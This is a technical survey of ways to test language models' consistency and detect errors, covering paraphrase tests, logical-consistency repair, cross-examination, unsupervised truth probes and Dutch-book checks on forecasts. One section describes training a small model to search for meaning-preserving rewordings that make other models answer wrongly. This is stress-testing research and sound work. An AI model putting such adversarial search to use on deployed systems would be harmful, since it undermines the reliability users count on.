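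Five people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions, and their judgements agreed with the automatic filter in 92.4% of cases on GSM8K, 94.6% on MATH-500, 96.9% on SimpleQA and 98.0% on TruthfulQA. Even small error rates add up when each question has many paraphrases. If 7.6% of GSM8K paraphrases were faulty and the faults occurred at random, about 47% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one faulty version (1 − 0.924⁸). Not every fault changes the answer, but one can be enough to stop a model from being correct on every version. The mismatch rate is less affected, because one faulty paraphrase in eight will rarely change the majority answer.

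Faghih and colleagues then repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised agreement with the human annotators to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate of Llama 3 8B hardly changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. Faulty paraphrases therefore explain little of the inconsistency in the weaker model, but they may explain a third to a half of it in the two stronger ones.

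### Searching for wordings that cause errors

Ordinary paraphrases may miss the wordings that cause the most errors. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to look for these wordings. The first stage of training rewarded paraphrases that kept the meaning and differed from one another. The second gave a higher reward when a paraphrase made another model, Qwen2.5-3B, give a wrong answer to a question it had originally answered correctly. A paraphrase earned no reward if DeepSeek-V3 judged that its meaning had changed.

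The researchers then tested other models on the questions that each model had originally answered correctly. The table shows the share of these questions on which a model failed after one paraphrase, and the share on which it failed for at least one of five paraphrases.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B: one / five | GPT-5: one / five |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 36.8% / 73.7% | 9.9% / 26.0% |
| PopQA | 37.3% / 81.5% | 8.3% / 17.6% |
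| TruthfulQA | 45.5% / 85.8% | 6.2% / 14.6% |

GPT-5 is much more stable than Qwen2.5-7B, although its test was probably harder. It had answered 55% of SimpleQuestions correctly, compared with 23% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the answers it had to defend included many that Qwen2.5-7B did not know. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it is also more than a year old.

Changes in meaning are a more serious concern here than in the study by Faghih and colleagues. Subtly changing a question's meaning is an easy way to produce a wrong answer, and training rewards any such change that DeepSeek-V3 does not detect. The evaluation also relies on an automatic judge of meaning, which may miss the same changes and count the resulting answers as errors. Yu and colleagues conclude from further analyses that changes in meaning do not account for the errors. Even so, the error rates were measured on wordings chosen to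 make the model fail, so ordinary users will see fewer errors.

### Adding a neutral sentence

Another way to avoid changing the question is to keep its wording and add text before it. Wu and colleagues do this in their cross-contextual consistency check, which compares answers with and without an added sentence. For a question about which record the singer Rosalía released in 2019, the added sentence might be that an artist can release a record in any year of their career. GPT-4.1 wrote these sentences and was instructed to stay on topic without supporting or contradicting any answer. The researchers collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences, all at temperature 1.

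To check that the sentences were neutral, the researchers compared the number of correct answers in the two conditions on high-school statistics questions. Across 26 models, the differences centred on zero, so the sentences did not help or hurt on average, though individual sentences could have done either.

The score measures how much the distribution of answers shifts. For answers that either match or don't, the formula is

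score = 1 − ½(a + b − 2c),

where a is the chance that two answers to the original question match, b is the same for two answers with added sentences, and c is the chance that one answer of each kind matches. Suppose a model answers A in 80% of the original runs and B in the rest, and splits evenly between them when the researchers add a sentence. Then a is 0.68, b is 0.5 and c is 0.5, so the score is 0.91.

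A model that guesses can get a perfect score on this formula. If it picks each of four options equally often in both conditions, a, b and c are all 0.25, and the score is 1. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also scores 1. The formula gives a low score only when the answers are fairly consistent within each condition but differ between the two.

An appendix gives a simpler version that uses c alone. Under this version, guessing evenly among four options scores 0.25 instead of 1, but a self-consistent error still scores 1. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.813, close to the main score's 0.823 and above that of plain repetition. It is the safer choice because its score falls both when answers shift between conditions and when they vary within a condition.

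The advantage over repetition is modest on most question sets. On the statistics questions, AUROC was 0.597, against 0.577 for repetition, and neither is much better than guessing. Wu and colleagues found that models answered many questions in this set wrongly but consistently. The largest gain was on CommonsenseQA, from 0.643 to 0.722. On SimpleQA, the added sentence improved detection for 10 of the 16 models and made it worse for five, including GPT-4.1, where AUROC fell from 0.762 to 0.742.

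The added text can be off topic. Random passages from the web gave an AUROC of 0.801 on SimpleQA, and sentences written by the small model Qwen3-8B gave 0.833. Irrelevant text can also shift the probabilities models state in forecasts.

However, some of the published numbers are inconsistent. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error for self-reported confidence was 0.867, which implies an accuracy of at most about 13%. Its calibration error for repetition was 0.186, so on average two repeated answers matched at most about 32% of the time. With a at 0.32 and b at its maximum of 1, the formula gives an average score of at least 0.34, at least 0.21 above the accuracy. But the reported calibration error for this score is only 0.052, so the published scores probably come from a calculation that differs from the formula in the appendix.

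The paraphrase results that Wu and colleagues use for comparison have a clearer problem. On the arithmetic set SVAMP, the AUROC for paraphrasing is exactly 0.020 below the AUROC for repetition for all 16 models, and the calibration error is exactly 0.015 higher. Separate measurements would not differ by the same amount every time, so we can't tell from these figures whether rewording or repetition detects more errors. They are also a reason to be cautious about the small gains from added sentences until other researchers reproduce those gains.

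### Changing the prompt format

Models' answers can also depend on details such as the order of the answer options. Ganesh and colleagues call this prompt multiplicity. A benchmark shows prompt multiplicity if at least two prompt formats lead the model to different answers on at least one question. Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions on which the model's answers differ between formats.

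A question counts as prompt-sensitive if the chance that two randomly chosen formats give the same answer is below 0.8. Suppose a model sees a question in ten formats and chooses A in nine of them and B in one. Two random draws then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the question is stable. If the model chooses A in eight formats and B in two, the probability is 0.68, and the question is prompt-sensitive. Both questions count towards ambiguity, because a single different answer is enough.

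The study covered eight benchmarks and 16 open models, all now old, from GPT-J (2021) to Llama 3 (2024). For the largest model in each of the six families, ambiguity was 17% to 23% on TruthfulQA, 37% to 47% on Wiki-FACTOR (identifying the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage), and 31% to 61% on Med-HALT. Average accuracy on Med-HALT barely changed.

The benchmark results are hard to compare because Ganesh and colleagues changed something different in each test. They shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, reordered the worked examples before the question on TruthfulQA, and used automatic paraphrases on Wiki-FACTOR. They attribute the stable errors on TruthfulQA to its focus on popular misconceptions, and suggest that models were guessing on Med-HALT. Both explanations may be right, but shuffling answer options may also change a model's answers more than reordering examples does.

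Comparing models on one benchmark avoids this problem. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT (34.8% and 34.6%), but their ambiguity was 60.5% and 31.0%. Many more of Llama 2 13B Chat's answers depend on the order of the options, and a ranking by accuracy would not show this difference.

### What error detectors respond to

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether common error detectors identify incorrect answers or prompt-sensitive ones. They used four detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT and two scores based on token probabilities. For each of the 16 models, they averaged each detector's scores separately over correct and incorrect answers, then tested whether the two averages differed reliably across models. They did the same for stable and prompt-sensitive answers.

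Across four detectors and three benchmarks, the averages for stable and prompt-sensitive answers differed significantly (p < 0.05) in 11 of 12 tests, while those for correct and incorrect answers differed significantly in only six of 12. On TruthfulQA, all four detectors showed a significant difference between stable and prompt-sensitive answers, but none showed one between correct and incorrect answers. This fits with the large number of stable errors on that benchmark.

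The paper's conclusion that detectors track consistency and not correctness is too strong, since half of the tests for correctness were also significant. The p-values show only whether the averages differ reliably, not how well a detector would sort individual answers. The researchers note that their test may understate what the detectors can do. Still, one would expect this pattern from scores that measure uncertainty without outside evidence.

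### Retrieval adds its own inconsistency

Outside evidence should help with stable errors, but searching for it adds another step that depends on the wording. Ganesh and colleagues added a search of Wikipedia to their models on Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER, a set of claims to verify. Their search program, BM25, ranks documents mainly by the words they share with the question, so replacing a word with a synonym can bring up a different document.

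Retrieval made more answers both stable and correct. Many errors that had been the same for every wording also began to vary with the wording, while a smaller number changed in the opposite direction. When a question's answers were unstable, the search program was much more likely to have retrieved different documents for different wordings. This correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the instability, because an obscure question might be difficult for both the search program and the model. The Capital One experiment is more direct evidence, because answers became more consistent when researchers kept the passages fixed.

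Ganesh and colleagues did not check whether their paraphrases on these two sets kept the original meaning, so some of the changes in documents and answers may have been appropriate. It is also not always bad for a consistently wrong answer to start changing with the wording. The answer is still wrong, but rewording the question can now expose the error.

### Do the facts change with the user?

The surrounding text may also describe the person asking. In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give different facts to different groups of people, out of concern that a model might tailor facts to a user's presumed politics. They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as vaccines, abortion and tariffs, and repeated each request for 100 invented users. The user descriptions gave details such as age, sex, education and occupation but did not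 state a political party, so a model would have had to guess the user's politics from the rest.

A program converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every pair of users, the researchers then calculated the cosine similarity of these lists, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Average scores ranged from 0.790 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.907 for Grok-3, with a mean of 0.866 across models. GPT-5 scored 0.880 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.879. Among topics, the average was lowest for the job market (0.787) and highest for the leaders of the G7 countries (0.895).

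These scores are difficult to interpret as evidence of political tailoring because each invented user got only one response per topic, at the default temperature. The scores therefore combine the effect of the description with ordinary variation between runs. That variation can be large. In the clinical-trial study by Yun and colleagues, nearly a quarter of repeated answers disagreed even though the question was unchanged.

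Text similarity also doesn't show whether two answers agree on the facts. "Employment rose" and "employment fell" may get a high similarity score, while two true statements about different aspects of a topic may get a low one. In an example that Banyas and colleagues describe as a contradiction, Gemma 3 4B told one user that older workers' participation in the labour force was rising steadily, and told another that it had dropped during the pandemic and then recovered. Both statements could be true of different periods.

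The low score for the job market may have a harmless explanation too. The descriptions include the user's occupation, and a model might reasonably choose different employment facts for a nurse and a welder. Banyas and colleagues instead suggest that models struggle with a subject that changes quickly. Technical failures also affected some results. The lowest score for any model and topic, 0.55 for Mixtral on US crime statistics, came from a set of responses that included many error messages.

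A more informative test would repeat the request several times for each user, then check whether responses to the same user are more alike than responses to different users. It would also check the claims for contradictions, because giving users different true facts calls for a different remedy than giving them conflicting claims.

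## Asking yes-or-no questions that are logically linked

A model with a fixed misconception can give the same wrong answer however a question is worded, so rewording alone may not expose the error. A checker can instead ask about other facts that would have to be true or false if the claim were true. For example, a model may say that a bat is a bird however it is asked, but contradict itself by also saying that bats have fur and that no bird does.

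### Building the questions and finding a conflict

The table shows four ways to build a second question from the claim that a sparrow is a bird.

| Link | Second question | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Is it false that a sparrow is a bird? | The opposite of the answer to the claim |
| Implication | Is a sparrow an animal? | Yes, if the model accepts the claim |
| Conjunction | Is a sparrow a bird and a trout a fish? | Yes if the model accepts both parts separately, otherwise no |
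| Disjunction | Is a sparrow a bird or a trout a mammal? | Yes if the model accepts at least one part separately, otherwise no |

Implication only works in one direction. If a model answers "no" to "Is a sparrow a bird?", it can still answer "yes" to "Is a sparrow an animal?" without being inconsistent.

To test a set of answers, a program looks for a way to mark each statement true or false that fits all the answers and all the rules. If there is none, the answers can't all be true. Comparing answers two at a time can miss a conflict. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Macaw, a question-answering model. Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird, that a bird has feet, and that a sparrow does not have feet. These answers conflict only when all three are taken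 together.

### Repairing the answers at the lowest cost

A conflict shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) proposed using the model's confidence in each answer to decide. A program looks for the set of answers with the lowest total confidence that can be changed to remove the conflict.

Suppose Macaw gave its three answers with confidences of 0.9 (a sparrow is a bird), 0.8 (birds have feet) and 0.6 (a sparrow has no feet). The rule is that if the first two statements are true, a sparrow has feet. There are eight possible combinations:

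| Sparrow is a bird | Birds have feet | Sparrow has feet | Cost of changes | Keeps the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 0 | no |
| true | true | true | 0.6 | yes |
| true | false | false | 0.8 | yes |
| false | true | false | 0.9 | yes |
| true | false | true | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | yes |
| false | true | true | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | yes |
| false | false | false | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | yes |
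| false | false | true | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 | yes |

Of the combinations that satisfy the rule, the one with the lowest penalty (0.6) changes the third answer, so the program concludes that a sparrow has feet. Computer scientists call this kind of problem weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability), and existing software can solve large cases without trying every combination.

BeliefBank also penalizes breaking a rule instead of forbidding it, because many rules have exceptions. If the penalty for breaking the rule about feet were only 0.5, the program would leave all three answers unchanged. The result also depends on the model's confidence being reasonable. If Macaw had been 0.95 confident that sparrows have no feet, the program would minimize the total penalty by denying that birds have feet, which would make the answers consistent but leave two of them wrong instead of one.

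Kassner and colleagues tested the method on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". They measured accuracy by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true statements that get a "yes"). Repair raised F1 from 69.3% to 85.8%. Also reminding the model of its relevant earlier answers before each new question raised F1 to 86.6%.

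Macaw's errors were well suited to this kind of repair because most were wrong "yes" answers. It answered "yes" to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its "yes" answers were right. One of the wrong ones was that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules that two categories exclude each other can remove many such errors. Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, and the program dropped "vertebrate" because dropping "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree. But the program also changed a correct "no" to "yes" on whether a rat is a cat. Several weak rules, based on answers such as "rats catch mice" and "rats have tails", together outweighed a strong rule against it.

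The test also favours the method, because Kassner and colleagues labelled some statements by hand and used the same rules to label the rest. The correct answers therefore fit the rules better than real facts would, since real facts have exceptions.

Writing rules by hand limits the method to subjects that somebody has covered. Mitchell and colleagues' system, ConCoRD, instead uses an entailment model to find the links between answers. In one example, a model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose that for Afghanistan the model gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.6 and Kabul 0.4, and for Georgia it gives Tbilisi 0.9. ConCoRD scores each pair of answers by multiplying their odds, p/(1 − p). If the two answers conflict, it also multiplies by one minus the entailment model's confidence in the conflict. With a confidence of 0.9, choosing Tbilisi twice scores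 1.5 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.35, while Kabul and Tbilisi score 0.67 × 9 ≈ 6, so ConCoRD changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

On the BeliefBank statements, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the smaller of two Macaw models from 0.831 to 0.914. Replacing the entailment model with the handwritten rules made the answers slightly more consistent (they broke 6.6% of those rules instead of 8.0%) but less accurate (F1 was 0.862). The gains in the two papers are not directly comparable, because the model's F1 before repair was much higher in the ConCoRD test.

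### Testing compound questions with a knowledge graph

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) built larger tests from knowledge graphs in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (for example, Thomas Mann, award winner, Nobel Prize in Literature). Their three datasets, FreebaseLFC, NELLLFC and WikiLFC, use facts from Freebase, NELL and Wikidata. The model received about 1,000 tokens of related facts from the graph with each question.

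An answer to a compound question is consistent if it matches the model's combined answers to its parts. Llama 2 7B was inconsistent when it accepted the joint claim that Brazil takes part in artistic gymnastics and that the sport was in the 2012 Olympics, but rejected the part about Brazil when asked separately. The researchers then trained three small models on 4,000 examples from FreebaseLFC, covering single facts, negations, and pairs joined by "and" or "or". The table shows the share of consistent answers on FreebaseLFC for one of these models and for GPT-4o, which they did not train.

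| Form of question | Llama 2 13B | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, and its negation | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| p and q | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| p or q | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| p or (q and r) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| p and (q or r) | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Chains (if p then q, if q then s) | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| "There is an x such that..." | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Training also helped with forms absent from the training examples. For the simple forms, average consistency over the three models and three datasets rose from 0.74 to 0.88, and accuracy from 0.69 to 0.88. The training rewarded correct answers, and a model that answers a compound question and all its parts correctly is automatically consistent. Longer training lowered scores on two of four general language benchmarks.

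The instructions may have caused much of the problem for the larger models. With a prompt to answer yes if the fact was in the context and no otherwise, consistency on single facts and their negations rose from 0.53 to 0.99 for Llama 2 70B and from 0.91 to 0.98 for GPT-4o. However, looking up a fact in a list requires little reasoning. These models also date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates probably don't apply to current ones.

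The results also show how the link between consistency and truth depends on the test. When a model judges a true statement and a false one that serves as its negation, consistent answers are either both right or both wrong, and inconsistent answers are always one of each. If c is the share of consistent pairs and r is the share of those that are right, then

accuracy = c × r + (1 − c)/2.

Before training, Llama 2 13B had an accuracy of 0.90 and a consistency of 0.81 on FreebaseLFC. This means that r, the share of consistent pairs with both answers right, was about 0.99, presumably because the context usually contained the answer. On claims from FEVER with handwritten negations, the small model Gemma 2B had a consistency of 0.95 but an accuracy of only 0.73. Its r was about 0.74, so roughly a quarter of its consistent pairs were wrong on both questions.

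A model can be perfectly consistent by always saying yes. Ghosh and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B to judge statements of the form "not (p or q)" and the equivalent "not p and not q". It accepted both forms every time, which gave it a consistency of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.25.

### Cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) has one language model question another instead of using fixed logical forms. The examiner model writes questions about a claim, and the model that made the claim answers them. The examiner can ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds in total, and then judges the claim correct or incorrect. The same model can play both roles with different instructions. In one example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When questioned, it names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and calls Hera the goddess of marriage, and the examiner rejects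 the claim.

The table gives the results, in percent, for ChatGPT in both roles. The examiner questioned the model three times about each claim, and the majority verdict counted. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Question set | Claims that were wrong | Precision | Recall | Correct claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1 | 86.6 | 75.8 | about 3 |
| TriviaQA | 22.8 | 84.5 | 80.8 | about 4 |
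| Natural Questions | 46.7 | 82.3 | 76.1 | about 14 |
| PopQA | 54.4 | 87.0 | 84.0 | about 15 |

Precision was similar on all four sets, but the examiner rejected far more of the correct claims on the sets where ChatGPT made more errors. When a model is often wrong about a subject, it may get the claim right but the supporting questions wrong. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure had a precision of 78% to 85% but caught only 18% to 36% of the wrong claims.

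Cohen and colleagues did not compare cross-examination with repeated sampling. Three examinations, averaging about seven questions each, took roughly as many calls as SelfCheckGPT's 20 samples. It is also unclear how much the follow-up questions help. The paper reports that removing them lowered GPT-3's F1 on Natural Questions from 78.0 to 68.3, but the 78.0 came from voting across three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so if the version without follow-ups was also a single examination, almost all of the difference came from voting.

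The method often fails when the model's wrong answers support each other. In one case, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, then repeated the number under questioning and added that three edges meet at each corner. These answers are consistent because both describe a cube, but an octahedron has six corners with four edges at each. The researchers read a sample of 96 examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had given at least one wrong supporting answer. The examiner did better on false claims that the researchers had told ChatGPT to invent, rejecting 87% to 99% of them, probably because ChatGPT could often produce the right answer.

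### When the checker makes the mistake

Linked questions are only useful if the links are correct, and negation is easy to get wrong. The negation of "some patients develop a rash" is "no patient develops a rash", not "some patients do not develop a rash", because the two "some" claims can both be true. The negation of "all swans are white" is "at least one swan is not white", not "no swans are white", because the "all" and "no" claims are both false. "Safe" and "dangerous" are not exact opposites either, which causes problems for checks of risk claims. A checker can test a generated negation by looking for a situation in which it and the original claim would both be true or both be false.

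Ghosh and colleagues' "negations" in the knowledge-graph datasets often fail this test, because they replace the object of a fact instead of denying the fact. For example, they pair "the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi" with a statement that the capital is Sorkh Qaleh, a place in Iran. A model that rejects both is wrong about Hanoi but hasn't contradicted itself, since the capital could be a third city. Accepting both statements in a pair can also be consistent. In their own example of an inconsistent model, Llama 2 7B accepted that the Golden Globe for best director had honoured both *Born on the Fourth of July* and *Chamada a Cobrar*. TheLLM was wrong about the second film, but the two answers don't conflict, because the award can honour many films over the years. The reported consistency scores therefore partly measure ordinary factual errors.

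Rules and entailment models introduce other errors. Kassner and colleagues assumed that neighbouring categories in a taxonomy exclude each other, which is only approximately true. When Mitchell and colleagues tested the larger Macaw model with each of three entailment models, F1 ranged from 0.892 to 0.931. The entailment model that did best on these statements did slightly worse than the other two on Natural Questions. Mitchell and colleagues reduced the errors caused by wrong links by ignoring links below a confidence threshold, which they set using labelled examples.

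### Why a coherent fiction passes

Even a perfect consistency checker can't distinguish a true set of answers from a false one that follows the same logical rules. If a model answers ten unrelated yes-or-no questions and their negations, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, consistent sets of answers, and only one is entirely correct. When some answers imply others, fewer sets are consistent, but false ones can remain. For example, a model could answer that Sherlock Holmes was a real detective, that he lived in Baker Street, that Baker Street is in London and that Holmes therefore lived in London, and no logical test would find an error.

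BeliefBank could improve accuracy because the researchers included facts about the world in its rules. One such fact is that nothing is both a bird and a fish, which logic alone doesn't establish. The improvement also relied on enough of Macaw's other answers being right to outweigh many of its errors.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use consistency to find what a model internally represents as true, even when its output is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", and records the model's hidden states for both. After removing the average difference between the two groups, it trains a probe without any labels. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version,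 and training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from always giving 0.5 for both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The probe was right on 71.2% of questions on average across five models and ten question sets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for a bias towards one answer. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. The loss is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so the method doesn't show which group of statements is the true one. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group. In the reversed labelling, "p and q" would count as true even when only one part did, so "and" would behave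 like "or".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the problem goes beyond this reversal. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", and set h to 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

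This probe satisfies the negation rule perfectly but only detects the word. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers tested this with film reviews and the model Chinchilla 70B. They randomly added "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. Many of the trained probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy, while average accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion and not the content of the review. The researchers note that those probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

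The negation rule may not have contributed much to the original results either. Burns and colleagues also tried a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the paired hidden states differ most, without requiring consistent probabilities. It scored 70.1%, close to the full method's 71.2%. Both methods seem to depend on truth being the most prominent remaining difference between the paired statements, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also points out that another difference may be more prominent.

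More logical rules would exclude simple distractions such as "Banana", but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect the main problem to remain. Representing what different political groups, cultures or famous people believe helps a model predict text written by many people. Those beliefs can satisfy the same rules as the model's own knowledge, so a search for consistency could find either.

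## Testing whether stated probabilities fit together

A checker can compare a model's forecasts with each other before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose a model puts the chance that a dam will fail within ten years at 2%, and the chance that it will fail within five years at 3%. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because a dam that fails within five years also fails within ten. Checking the 2% against the outcome could take a decade, and even then a single dam would be weak evidence about whether 2% was right.

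*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for models whose answers people cannot grade, either because the model is better at the task than any person or because nobody knows the answer yet. In one example, Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, sometimes gave very different chances of winning for a position and for the same position on a rotated board. An amateur can spot this conflict without being able to judge either evaluation.

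They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions with linked variants, and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 on negation, with strong violations in 10.9% of pairs compared with 52.6%. On conditional probabilities it was only a little better, at 58.8% compared with 68.6%. Repeating questions word for word showed that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations between paraphrases.

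### Probabilities as betting odds

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti linked the rules of probability to betting in 1937. In his argument, a forecaster has to accept any bet at its own stated probabilities. A bettor can buy or sell tickets that pay 1 if an event happens. The price of a ticket is the event's stated probability, so a ticket on a 30% event costs 0.30. A Dutch book is a set of bets that earns the bettor a profit whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a finite set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it.

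In the earlier example, a model puts the chance of a side effect at 30% and the chance of no side effect at 80%. The bettor sells one ticket on each outcome, at 0.30 and 0.80, and collects 1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out 1, so the bettor keeps 0.10 in either case.

Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the "if and only if" is useful because, if a search over all possible bets finds no Dutch book, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

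Most checks use one of four rules:

- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Implication: if A entails B, then P(A) cannot exceed P(B). A severe flood is a flood, so it can't be the more probable of the two.
- Conjunction: P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A) or P(B), and cannot be less than P(A) + P(B) − 1. If a storm has a probability of 0.7 and a flood 0.6, the probability of both is between 0.3 and 0.6.
- Conditional probability: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If a storm has a probability of 0.2 and half of storms cause a flood, the probability of a storm that causes a flood is 0.1.

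### Measuring the size of a violation

A forecaster that gives 48% one day and 50% the next is incoherent but may still be useful, so researchers need to measure how serious a violation is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the arbitrage profit, which is the amount a bettor could win for certain. If prices were fixed, the bettor could win an unlimited amount by repeating the same bets, so the paper treats the forecaster as a market maker that changes its price as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p earns ln p − ln p₀ if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it does not.

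Suppose that a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The second answer implies a probability of 0.4 for the event. The bettor picks a single probability p and moves both prices to match it, which earns

2 ln p − ln 0.5 − ln 0.4 if the event happens, and

2 ln(1 − p) − ln 0.5 − ln 0.6 if it does not.

The first amount rises with p and the second falls, so the guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal. This happens at p ≈ 0.449, where both are about 0.01. For any probabilities a for the event and b for its negation, the same steps give

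profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the sum in brackets is √0.20 + √0.30 = 0.9949, and the profit is 0.0102. Paleka and colleagues counted any set of answers that scored 0.01 or more as a failure.

The logarithms make the measure more sensitive near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.01 for a harm and 0.89 for its absence also miss 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057. The threshold is still too lenient for rare harms. If a model puts the chance of an accident at 1% under one wording and 0.1% under another, the corresponding formula for paraphrases gives 0.0047, which passes. A safety engineer would care about a tenfold difference, so a checker of rare risks would need a lower threshold or a measure that compares ratios.

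### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested whether coherence predicts accuracy, using 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. The researchers knew the outcomes, but the events happened after the models' training data ended. They used GPT-4o to write the linked questions and tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, most of them with and without written reasoning.

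They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25. The table lists their ten checks and the correlation between each check's arbitrage profit and the Brier score. A positive correlation means more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

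| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A entails B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | The larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
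| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks were the best guide to accuracy on both sets. Most of the other checks were unreliable, and the correlation for the negation check changed sign between the two sets. The individual correlations are imprecise because the comparison included at most 15 forecasters.

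General ability probably explains part of the link, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, slightly lower than the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks combined. A second measure of incoherence, which allows for random error in the forecasts, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All these correlations compare forecasters with each other, so they don't show which of a forecaster's individual answers to distrust.

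### Searching for every possible Dutch book

Checking one rule at a time can miss a conflict, just as comparing yes-or-no answers in pairs can. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) instead had a program search all the bets that a set of events allows. They drew 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) between August and December 2025. For each, the model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and had to forecast the next day's return, z.

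The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Combining these ranges gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "z is between −1 and 1". Each model estimated the probability of each event in a separate session, so it could not see its other answers. Including the variations described below, the study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

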